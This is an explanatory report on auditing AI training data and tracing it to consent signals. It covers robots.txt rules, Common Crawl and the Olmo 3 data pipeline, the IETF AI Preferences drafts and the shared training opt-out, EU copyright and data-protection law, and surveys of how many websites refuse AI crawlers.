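# Auditing AI Training Data and Tracing It to Consent Signals

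## What it means to trace training data to consent

AI developers make language models and image generators by training them on enormous collections of text, pictures and code, and they take most of that material from the public web. A training-data audit tries to establish what went into a given model. Tracing the data to consent adds a harder question: had the people behind each item agreed to this use, or refused it? They can do either through a consent signal, which is any recorded statement by a website or rightholder that permits or refuses a use of its material. A licence is a consent signal. So is a clause in a site's terms of service, and so is a rule in robots.txt, the text file in which a website lists the pages that named crawlers may fetch. (A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically.)

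Outsiders start with very little information. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared the documentation of 41 model releases with 24 criteria for disclosure about training data and methods. The average release met 8.9 of them. The industry average is probably lower, since the sample contained only models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Of the 27 releases that came with weights but little else, five met the criterion on how the developer had acquired its data.

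Better disclosure would help, but the trace would still be long because the material changes hands several times between a website and a training run.

### One article's route into a model

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about hospital waiting lists on its website in March 2024. A freelance journalist wrote it, and it names a patient. This hypothetical article follows a real route into training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of models whose data and code anyone can inspect.

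The route begins at Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Its crawler, CCBot, reads the newspaper's robots.txt and, if the file allows it, fetches some of the site's pages. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive generally holds a random selection of a site's pages, so it may include the sports report but not the waiting-list article.

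For Olmo 3, the developers took 104 of the archive's periodic releases, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text from each page, then removed spam, adult content, very short and very long pages, repetitive pages and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

The developers then removed duplicates in three passes. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers and footers, left 9.8 billion; they kept only the most recently crawled version in each group. In the last pass, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each in the collection. That left 9.7 billion documents.

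The developers sorted the resulting pool by topic and quality into 480 bins, drew more heavily on the higher-quality bins, and mixed in academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia entries. About a third of the web documents in the pool contributed to the final corpus (the collection of material assembled for training). The corpus held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from Common Crawl.

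The photograph beside the article would enter a dataset by a different route. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions that its curators extracted from Common Crawl. They kept the address of each image file but not the address of the page that showed it, so if the newspaper stores its pictures with a hosting company, the link points to that company. Anyone who trains on CommonPool must also download the pictures from these links, and by then a file may have changed or disappeared.

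### The four links

To conclude that a particular model used this article against the newspaper's wishes, an auditor has to establish four things:

- which consent signals the newspaper's site carried on the day of collection
- who collected the article
- which corpus it entered
- which model the developer trained on that corpus

Losing any one of them breaks the trace, and each is easy to lose.

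Tracing a document to consent requires the signals that were in force on the day it was collected. If the newspaper started refusing AI crawlers in July 2024, its robots.txt would now show a refusal, even though CCBot fetched the article in March, when the file contained no such rule. Judging past collection by current signals could cause the same mistake across an entire corpus. C4, which is widely used, comes from a crawl in April 2019. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, found that the share of tokens under full robots.txt restrictions in C4 and two similar corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024, so most of those refusals came years after C4 was collected. To recover past signals, Longpre and colleagues used monthly copies of robots.txt files and terms pages from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, which has gaps. The evidence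 is better for CCBot, because Common Crawl has published the robots.txt responses it received since the crawl of August 2016. Those files don't cover a site's terms of service, which Longpre and colleagues found frequently contradict its robots.txt.

Who collected the text matters because a robots.txt rule usually names the crawlers it applies to. If the newspaper's July rule names only GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses for training data, then OpenAI can obey the rule and still receive later articles through Common Crawl. Many sites that refuse AI crawlers by name don't block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Among the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, the share that also block CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. So finding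 a newspaper's text in a model does not show that the model's developer ignored a refusal.

Refusals sent by letter reach developers even less reliably. In 2025, Common Crawl began to publish a registry of the legal opt-out requests it had received, saying that many users of its data did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). An opt-out is a consent signal that refuses a use otherwise treated as allowed. In its submission to a UK government consultation, Common Crawl argued that those who train on the data should apply the opt-outs, rather than the archive itself. Publishers want the archive to act. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that lawyers for the trade body Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what its datasets already held. According to Search Engine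 Land, the letter alleged that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and later cited technical costs and delays. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, had earlier denied an accusation in *The Atlantic* that it had lied to publishers. Whoever is right, an auditor cannot treat a removal request as proof of removal, or a registry entry as proof that a developer knew about the request.

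A web archive can contain much more than the training corpus drawn from it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, part of its evidence, as the Mozilla Foundation recounts, was that Common Crawl held a great deal of the newspaper's content when ChatGPT launched. That is decent evidence that OpenAI could have used the content, but weaker evidence that it did. The Olmo 3 figures suggest why, since only about one in eighty of the original documents reached the final corpus, although the odds for a distinct article are better because many of the documents were repeat captures of the same page. Islam and Zaman note more generally that naming Common Crawl as a source leaves open which material the developer selected.

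Deduplication can also lead an auditor to check the wrong website's consent signals. Suppose a partner site reprints the waiting-list article and CCBot fetches the reprint in September. The Olmo 3 procedure would keep the reprint, because it was captured later, and discard the original. If the partner's robots.txt allows everything, an auditor who matches web addresses to consent signals will record no refusal for the article. Little else in the corpus would correct the error. *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known web pipelines, those of C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, as extracting no page metadata such as the publication date. These pipelines presumably also lose any licence that the newspaper records only in the page's metadata.

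Even when a document is in a training corpus, an auditor needs to check whether the model was trained on it. The Olmo 3 developers trained their smaller model on the whole mix but stopped the main run of the larger one at 5.5 trillion tokens, so roughly 7% of the mix was not used at that stage. The uncertainty is far greater for Meta's later Llama models. Meta's report on the first Llama named the data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports gave no equivalent breakdown, as Islam and Zaman show. Tracing an article to the first Llama's training data therefore doesn't establish whether Llama 3.1 was trained on it.

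### Material that no crawler fetched

The steps the article has gone through so far are part of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer turns that model into a usable assistant with much smaller sets of example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can grade. Olmo 3 also had an intermediate stage, which used a 100-billion-token mix of high-quality web text, problems and worked solutions. An article can enter the training data at any stage, and it doesn't always come from a crawler.

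If a newspaper sells its archive to an AI developer, its consent is recorded in a contract. The site's robots.txt file may still disallow every AI crawler, but that has no bearing on the deal. The contract is usually private, and it does not show whether anyone asked the freelance journalists whose work is in the archive.

Somebody might instead paste the article into a chatbot whose operator trains on conversations. The permission then comes from the product's terms and the user's settings, but the user has no authority to give permission for the newspaper. The pasted text has no web address attached, so an auditor can't look up the site's consent signals.

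AI-generated data is the hardest case to trace. A developer can have one model write thousands of questions and answers and then train another on them. Parts of Olmo 3's post-training used this method. If the older model's training data included the waiting-list article, the newer model may learn the article's facts without being trained on any of its sentences. Tracing those facts to their source then requires checking the older model's training data, which may belong to a different company.

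For these routes, the evidence has to come from the developer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what a developer would have to log. For pre-training, the log would include the source, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, the filtering applied to it, the resulting dataset version and the training run that used it. For later stages, it would also include the approvals behind each dataset and the origin of any human feedback. The scheme comes with working software, but it is a proposal and does not establish that developers keep such records now.

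### Used, refused, unlawful

People arguing about training data often conflate three questions: whether the developer used an item, whether anyone had refused that use, and whether the use broke the law. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A newspaper may refuse every crawler and never appear in a corpus, and a developer may use an article despite a clear refusal and still have a legal defence. Lee and colleagues note that in recent US cases involving Anthropic and Meta, training on copyrighted works counted as fair use, while the alleged collection of copies from pirated sources remained in contention. That dispute was about how the companies had obtained the works, which is the collector link again. The European Union ties refusal and legality much more closely. Its copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder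 has reserved that use, so a valid opt-out can remove the permission. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) notes more generally that the legal effect of a stated preference depends on the legal context. In November 2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) still described the legal status of AI training as unclear.

It can also be unclear what counts as using data. To score web pages for quality, the Olmo 3 developers trained a filter partly on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations influenced which web pages the model learned from, whether or not it trained on the conversations themselves.

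Failing to opt out of AI training is not the same as consenting to it. Longpre and colleagues expressly decline to infer consent from a missing robots.txt file or a lack of restrictions, and they are right. In Lawenda's survey, between 0.70% and 3.82% of the listed sites in each country opted out, and it would be absurd to conclude that all the others agreed. Most website owners do not write their own robots.txt; a platform or hosting company does it for them. The EU rule does allow use when nobody has opted out, but that permission comes from the legislature, not the journalist. In their letter to Common Crawl, publishers go further and argue that copyright law is not an opt-out system.

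A refusal can also come from a default setting that nobody deliberately chose. Lawenda matched robots.txt files to the templates of the companies that supply them and found that default settings produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Some shop owners counted as refusing AI training may never have heard of the setting.

It is also unclear whose consent is at issue. The newspaper controls the website, the journalist may own the copyright, and the patient has neither but may have the most to lose. Even within copyright, the answer is unsettled. *A Thousand Times No (2025)*, a discussion of opt-outs in practice, lists who counts as the rightholder among the points still debated in the EU. Auditors mostly work around the problem. Lee and colleagues found ownership of images extremely difficult to trace, so they treated whoever had placed a picture on a web page as its owner.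 That is a sensible assumption for a study of tens of millions of images, but the results reflect the wishes of people who run websites far better than those of authors, and barely reflect those of the people in the pictures.

### What auditors can reach

How much of this an auditor can establish depends on what material they can obtain, and the usual terms for access are confusing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access that includes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to the logs and prompts of a company that deploys someone else's model. For simplicity, the sections below are organized by the material itself, from websites and documents to the corpus, the finished model and records disclosed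 in lawsuits.

| Material | Who can usually reach it | What it can establish about the article |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents: archived robots.txt files, terms pages, descriptions of datasets, the summaries that EU law requires of developers | Anyone | The signals on the day, and whatever the developer chose to disclose about corpus and model |
| The corpus | Anyone, for the few open ones; otherwise the developer | Whether the article is there, and under which web address |
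| The model's outputs | Any user | Sometimes, that the article was in the training data, if the model reproduces a long passage |
| The model's internal probabilities | Anyone, if the weights are downloadable; otherwise evaluators whom the developer admits | A statistical judgement on whether the article was in the training data (membership inference) |
| The developer's records | The developer's staff; courts and regulators with power to demand them | Potentially all four links |

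*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how outside researchers generally work from a deployed model's outputs, while internal teams may see the whole training pipeline. Only the developer's records could cover every link, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" get access even to the training data. A model's outputs and probabilities are much easier to obtain. They can suggest that the waiting-list article was in the training data, but they cannot show who fetched it or what the newspaper's robots.txt contained that morning.

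## How websites and authors signal consent or refusal

Most tracing starts with robots.txt, so it helps to know exactly how a crawler reads one. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in September 2022. If the newspaper in the earlier example wanted to refuse OpenAI's training crawler and leave all others free, its file could look like this:

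```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each of the two groups begins with a user agent, the name by which a crawler identifies itself, followed by rules about parts of the site. A rule with a single slash as its path covers every page. GPTBot follows the group under its own name and ignores the rest of the file. CCBot has no group of its own, so it follows the one marked with an asterisk, which applies to any crawler the file doesn't name. If two rules in a group cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so a site can, for example, refuse a crawler access to everything except its press releases.

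If a site has no robots.txt, a crawler may fetch anything. If a request for the file returns a server error, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. Crawlers may also keep a copy of the file, normally for up to 24 hours, so a visit a few hours after a new refusal isn't necessarily a violation. These rules don't physically block crawlers, and RFC 9309 states explicitly that they are not a form of access authorization.

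Koster designed the format to control fetching, which is awkward for a site that wants search engines to list its pages but doesn't want anyone to train on them. The site can refuse training alone if the company uses a separate crawler for it. Google uses its ordinary crawlers for both purposes, so it created Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site can disallow that name to refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding, which means giving a model retrieved pages to draw on while it answers.

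### Terms, tags and registries

Terms of service can set conditions that robots.txt can't express. For example, a newspaper could permit academic research and refuse commercial training, or ask for payment. But lawyers write these clauses for people, and a crawler that visits millions of sites can't easily act on them. Open Future (2024) left out reservations in terms and conditions when it examined machine-readable opt-outs, but acknowledged some debate about what "machine-readable" means.

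Tags apply to individual pages or files. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced "noai" and "noimageai" in 2022, and other sites have copied them, although no standards body has adopted them. Publishers can also use the more elaborate TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol to reserve their rights and link to their licensing terms. IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news media, includes the protocol in its opt-out checklist for publishers.

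An image file can also contain a refusal. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes a metadata field that records whether the rightholder permits data mining, and a signed statement that can permit or refuse training. Both stay with the image when someone copies it. IPTC finds that sites are inconsistent about using several of these mechanisms together.

A registry collects refusals in one place, separate from the websites, and works only if developers consult it. Spawning, a company that runs one, registers opt-outs for individual media files and intends developers to look them up at the time of training. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that it registers files individually because a web page usually contains only links to its pictures.

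### The AI Preferences drafts

At the end of 2025, Open Future called the mechanisms for signaling consent or refusal "divergent". The IETF had already set up the AI Preferences working group to fix this, and the group has adopted two drafts. One defines what a site can permit or refuse, and the other defines how to attach that choice to a page.

The vocabulary draft, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories in its September version:

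- **AI training:** using an item to modify the learned parameters of a generative model
- **AI use:** giving an item to a generative model as input when the user did not directly provide it, which would include most grounding
- **Search:** selecting items and directing users to them, with a link to the original and only such excerpts as help users judge relevance

A site can allow or disallow each one. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify how a developer should treat that.

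These definitions permit more than the category names suggest. Training a model that only classifies or scores text does not count as AI training, so a developer could use the waiting-list article to train a quality filter like the one used for Olmo 3, despite the newspaper's refusal. The search category overrides the other two, so a company could train a model on the article even if the site refused AI training, as long as the site allowed search and the company used the model only for search as defined.

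The attachment draft, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, adds a new instruction, "Content-Usage". A server can send it in the header that accompanies a page, or a site can put it in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Under these rules every crawler may fetch every page, but the site has asked developers not to train on any of them.

None of this is formally settled, and the vocabulary draft carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group is close to settling its definition of AI training and, after heated discussion, has mostly reached provisional agreement on search. It still disagrees about the third category, which participants have variously called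 AI use, inference and grounding. That category matters a great deal commercially, because a chatbot that summarises today's article can take readers from the newspaper even if no model ever trains on it.

### One refusal for several companies

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted another draft, with a simpler mechanism: a shared training opt-out, which the press calls a "policy token". A site writes an ordinary robots.txt group for a crawler that does not exist. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

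```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training, as the vocabulary draft defines it, on everything except the press kit, for which it states a preference in favour. The fake name could let many current crawlers handle Kelley's version sooner than a new instruction like Content-Usage. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards any robots.txt line it doesn't recognise but can already read a group.

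A group marked with an asterisk never counts as a shared opt-out, and a file without the new group expresses no preference. So a site that has spent years refusing AI crawlers one by one still has to add the new group, although its old rules still apply to the crawlers they name. The new group governs only how content is used, so a company that respects it can still send its training crawler to the page. A visit recorded in the newspaper's server log would therefore no longer be evidence of a breach.

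The four companies behind the idea have promised different things:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* commits the company to implementing the signal "in the coming months" and keeps its existing crawler controls. It describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training". That may be narrower than the IETF category, which includes any change to a generative model's parameters, but OpenAI has said that details will follow.
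- **Google:** In the announcement quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google aims for 2027, and its crawler documentation narrows that to early 2027. It will treat the shared opt-out as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that name. A site that refuses training will therefore also drop out of grounding in Gemini's apps.
- **Microsoft:** It will honour the opt-out from 1 February 2027 as it crawls, according to the timeline in Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Grounding gets its own setting, so a publisher can refuse training and still let Microsoft's Copilot cite its articles.
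- **Anthropic:** Kelley told the working group's mailing list that the company "has already started implementing support", without giving a date.

Meta has not committed itself. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports only that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

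The same two lines in a robots.txt file will therefore have different effects at different companies, and conflicts between rules add to the differences. Under the vocabulary draft, the most restrictive preference applies unless there is another way to settle the conflict. Google will instead let an explicit permission for Google-Extended override a shared opt-out. Microsoft will let a tag on a single page override robots.txt. As of Sasson's report, OpenAI had not said what it would do if the shared opt-out contradicted a rule for GPTBot.

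An old refusal can also lapse without the site changing anything. Microsoft has treated two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as restrictions on training and grounding, but it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. If a site adopts either of the new preferences on even a few pages, Microsoft will ignore the old tags across the entire site. An auditor who finds NoArchive on an archived page will need to know which company's rules applied and when.

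The IETF's page for Kelley's draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, describes it as "not endorsed by the IETF" and as having "no formal standing" in the standards process. Anyone can submit such a draft, and Cooper puts the number at over 1,000 a year. She argues convincingly that the lack of formal standing may not matter, because the entry will become the standard in practice if the largest search and AI companies all read it and enough sites add it.

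### What a signal cannot record

Robots.txt, terms of service and the shared opt-out all apply to a location, so they cover an article at the newspaper's address but not a reprint at a partner's address or a copy that a reader pasted into a forum. Newton-Rex's first objection to opt-out schemes in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) is that authors cannot opt out downstream copies of their work. This is probably the most serious limit, because people copy popular works the most.

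Signals attached to the work itself would work better, but they also have problems. Metadata in an image file is copied along with the file, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the image to a platform that removes it. Plain text has no place for such metadata. If developers checked every document against a registry of fingerprints computed from the contents of works, they could recognise copies, but they might still miss a translation or a long excerpt.

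Another gap is timing, because a robots.txt rule applies only to future visits, not to copies a crawler has already taken. A signal about use could in principle cover those copies too, if developers checked the newspaper's current preference before each training run, as Spawning wants. But Keller and Thomson expressly leave open whether, how and when anyone should follow a preference. So if the newspaper refuses training in 2027, a company holding a copy from 2025 will have to decide for itself whether the refusal applies to a model it trains in 2028.

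Most signals, including robots.txt rules, also come with no record of when the owner added them and no confirmation that a developer has read them. The newspaper can see from its server log that GPTBot requested the file at 6:40 one morning, but not what OpenAI did with the response. Under one passage in the vocabulary draft, complying with training preferences would include passing them on with the model, either by listing the full range of preferences attached to the training material or by stating which uses are consistent with them. This would partly supply the missing confirmation and be very useful to auditors, but the working group has not decided whether to keep the passage.

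A preference in robots.txt may not be the author's. Keller and Thomson warn that it implies only that a server is its source. The freelance journalist who wrote the waiting-list article, for example, cannot edit the newspaper's file. She could register her own refusal elsewhere, and the draft's rule for conflicts would give it priority over the newspaper's permission, but only if the developer had chosen to read that registry.

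### The legal weight of a refusal

Refusals carry the most legal weight in the European Union. *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (Keller and Warso, 2023) explains that the 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but under Article 4(3) it does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use, which for online material must be done "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The directive's preamble gives a website's terms and conditions as an example of such means, which is odd because terms are usually written in ordinary prose.

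The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets of image links and captions, for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 from a stock-photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, so it did not need to decide whether the agency's clause was machine-readable. It said in passing that it was inclined to think so, because modern AI can understand ordinary prose. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court upheld the result but held that the clause was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, so LAION could also rely on the general exception.

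If the higher court is right, the same sentence in a site's terms could be a valid refusal for a crawl in 2026 even if it wasn't for one in 2021. An auditor would then have to establish both what the site had published and what software could read at the time. Both rulings concern making a dataset, so neither settles whether training a model on it is lawful.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice also commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as defined in RFC 9309. They commit to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable and widely used by rightholders. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed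 the code, but Meta refused.

The shared opt-out is consistent with the Code, as Google says, but the Code may not yet require anyone to honour it. A crawler that strictly follows RFC 9309 obeys the group with its own name and skips one addressed to "__usage_ai-training". The shared opt-out would therefore have to qualify as one of the other protocols the Code covers, but it is not an adopted standard and is not yet widely used. The European Commission could remove the doubt by including it in a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols, on which it began consulting in December 2025. Signatories would find it hard to justify ignoring a listed protocol.

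Data-protection law, not copyright law, protects the patient named in the article. Developers who scrape personal data in the EU generally claim a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people whose data they collect. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on scraping in 2026. Its December 2024 opinion on AI models had already listed safeguards that can help a developer's interest outweigh those of the people affected. They include skipping sites that object through robots.txt and keeping a list where individuals can object before collection starts. The objection list is the only mechanism in this section that the patient could use without asking the newspaper.

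### The dispute over opting out

Many publishers object to the whole arrangement because it puts the work on them. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including the New York Times and The Economist. SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, reads Kelley's draft as treating training as permitted until a publisher refuses. A file without the new group expresses no preference, but if developers keep training on such pages, the effect is the one Springer describes. He also said that large companies backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

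Cooper argues that Google and Microsoft could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training in the same place, but left this out. Together, the two companies run almost the entire web search market, and the working group had a search definition nearly ready.

Developers and their trade groups want one signal that software can read across the whole web. This is reasonable, because a newspaper that refuses crawlers by name has to keep adding new companies to its list, and a developer can't reliably interpret millions of differently worded terms pages. OpenAI describes its support as voluntary, and on the same day it published a post titled *Fair use benefits everyone*, so it is offering the opt-out without conceding that it needs permission.

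Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent websites, called the shared opt-out "window dressing", though he granted that it was worth having as an additional control. His main complaint is that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This is the strongest objection because the companies could fix this problem themselves. A developer could check Common Crawl's published robots.txt records for the shared opt-out before training on any page from the archive. A company buying scraped material could require the same records from the seller and discard any pages that came without them.

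## Surveys of websites: how much of the web now refuses AI training

Anyone can fetch a website's robots.txt, so researchers can count refusals across millions of sites without help from AI developers. Their results range from under 1% to 60% of sites, depending on which sites they include and what they treat as a refusal.

*Consent in Crisis*, the 2024 audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, was the first large survey. It examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Its "head sample" combined the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 after removing overlaps. The researchers drew another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. They gathered monthly archived copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

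The researchers counted a domain as fully restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one crawler on their list from the whole site. The list covered crawlers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, and from two nonprofits, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine. The language model GPT-4o sorted the terms pages into categories and scored between 85% and 92% against hand-labelled samples.

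By April 2024, full restrictions covered about 5% of all tokens in C4 but at least 28% of those from its most important sources. Across the three head samples, the fully restricted share had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites account for much of this rise. Nearly 45% of their tokens in the head sample were fully restricted, up from 3%. Terms of service restricted 45% of all C4 tokens.

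Websites refused some AI companies far more often than others. Sites behind 25.9% of C4's head tokens refused OpenAI, while sites behind only 4.1% refused Meta. This is probably because more website owners had heard of GPTBot than knew the name of Meta's crawler, rather than because they trusted Meta more. About 4.5% of the sites tried to refuse Anthropic but used the wrong name. They disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said it did not use, but left out its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. A crawler that follows robots.txt to the letter could ignore those rules, even though the owners' wishes were obvious.

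### Why the percentages disagree

Estimates of how much of the web refuses AI training depend most on what is counted. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains but on only 3.4% of randomly chosen domains. Counting tokens shows how much text a developer would lose by complying, while counting sites comes closer to showing how many owners object. However, a site count gives a newspaper with a million articles the same weight as a bakery's home page.

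Stanford HAI's widely read *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* incorrectly describes restrictions in C4's actively maintained domains as having "jumped from 5–7% to 20–33%". Both ranges are from April 2024. The 5–7% range is for the complete corpora, and the 20–33% range is for the head samples.

The surveys differ most on terms of service. The earlier survey found that terms restricted 45% of C4 tokens in 2024, while Lawenda estimated from a sample of terms pages in five countries that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites opt out in their terms. Lawenda counted sites instead of tokens and looked only for refusals of text and data mining or AI training. Most of the clauses in the earlier survey ban automated crawling without mentioning AI. In C4's head sample, terms of that kind covered about 56% of tokens, and terms that ban both crawling and AI covered about 4%. An auditor therefore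 has to decide whether a general ban on crawling, perhaps written in 2015, counts as a refusal of AI training. For about 35% of the head tokens, the terms banned crawling but robots.txt imposed no restriction.

A survey can also count either the sites that refuse at least one AI crawler or only those that refuse all of them. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026), a small study by a company that checks crawler settings, reports both. In its US sample, 29.3% of sites blocked at least one of eight training crawlers, but only 9.0% blocked all eight. In Canada, the figures were 13.2% and 2.5%.

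Partial blocks matter less than one might expect, because robots.txt rules that name an AI crawler usually block it from the whole site. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that when reputable news sites mention an AI crawler, they block it from the entire site 98.4% of the time. Most robots.txt files close a few directories, such as login or search pages, to all crawlers, and counting those would make most of the web look restricted.

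Survey results also depend on how sites that refuse to serve robots.txt are counted. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) first reported that 25.2% of the top 10,000 sites with a known policy blocked GPTBot. Four days later the publisher cut that to 16.8%. It had counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler because their servers rejected its request for robots.txt, but under RFC 9309 a crawler may treat such a response as if the site had no robots.txt. The correction follows the standard, but it means that sites whose servers reject unknown bots no longer count as refusing them.

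Historical surveys are also limited by gaps in the archives they use. The Wayback Machine visits obscure sites less often, so a new rule may show up months late, and Longpre and colleagues had to exclude domains it could not supply. Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl have a different bias, because a site that blocks CCBot rarely appears on them. Lawenda measured this bias in Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes its full list. In a random sample from the registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites that Common Crawl had recorded, so the Common Crawl list understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

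### From the 2024 forecast to late 2026

Longpre and colleagues also projected their figures a year ahead, on the strong assumption that existing trends would continue. They expected full restrictions to cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of the three corpora by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7–11%, and another 7 to 11 points of the head samples.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest check on the forecast. It compared FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages selected from Common Crawl, with the robots.txt rules in force in January 2025, and found that honouring them would remove 8% of its tokens. That fits the forecast, but the test is imperfect because FineWeb-Edu is a different corpus. The 8% also understates the total, since FineWeb-Edu already lacked pages from sites that had refused CCBot before the crawl.

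Other researchers have counted sites instead. *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) provides an early baseline from 42 million robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. The table lists both papers' results alongside those of the surveys already mentioned.

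| Date | Sites | What counted as a refusal | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 million robots.txt files | Full block of Google-Extended | 1.6% | *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* |
| May 2025 | Reputable news sites | Full block of any of 63 AI crawlers | 60% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Top million | Full block of GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
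| September 2025 | Top thousand | Full block of GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any signal refusing AI training | 0.70–3.82% | Lawenda |
| November 2026 | Top 10,000, where robots.txt was readable | Block of GPTBot | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |

Refusals of AI crawlers have grown fastest among news sites. The share of reputable news sites that refuse at least one AI crawler was 23% in September 2023 and had more than doubled by May 2025. Refusals have grown more slowly among popular sites in general, and hardly at all across the rest of the web. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity ranking opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country.

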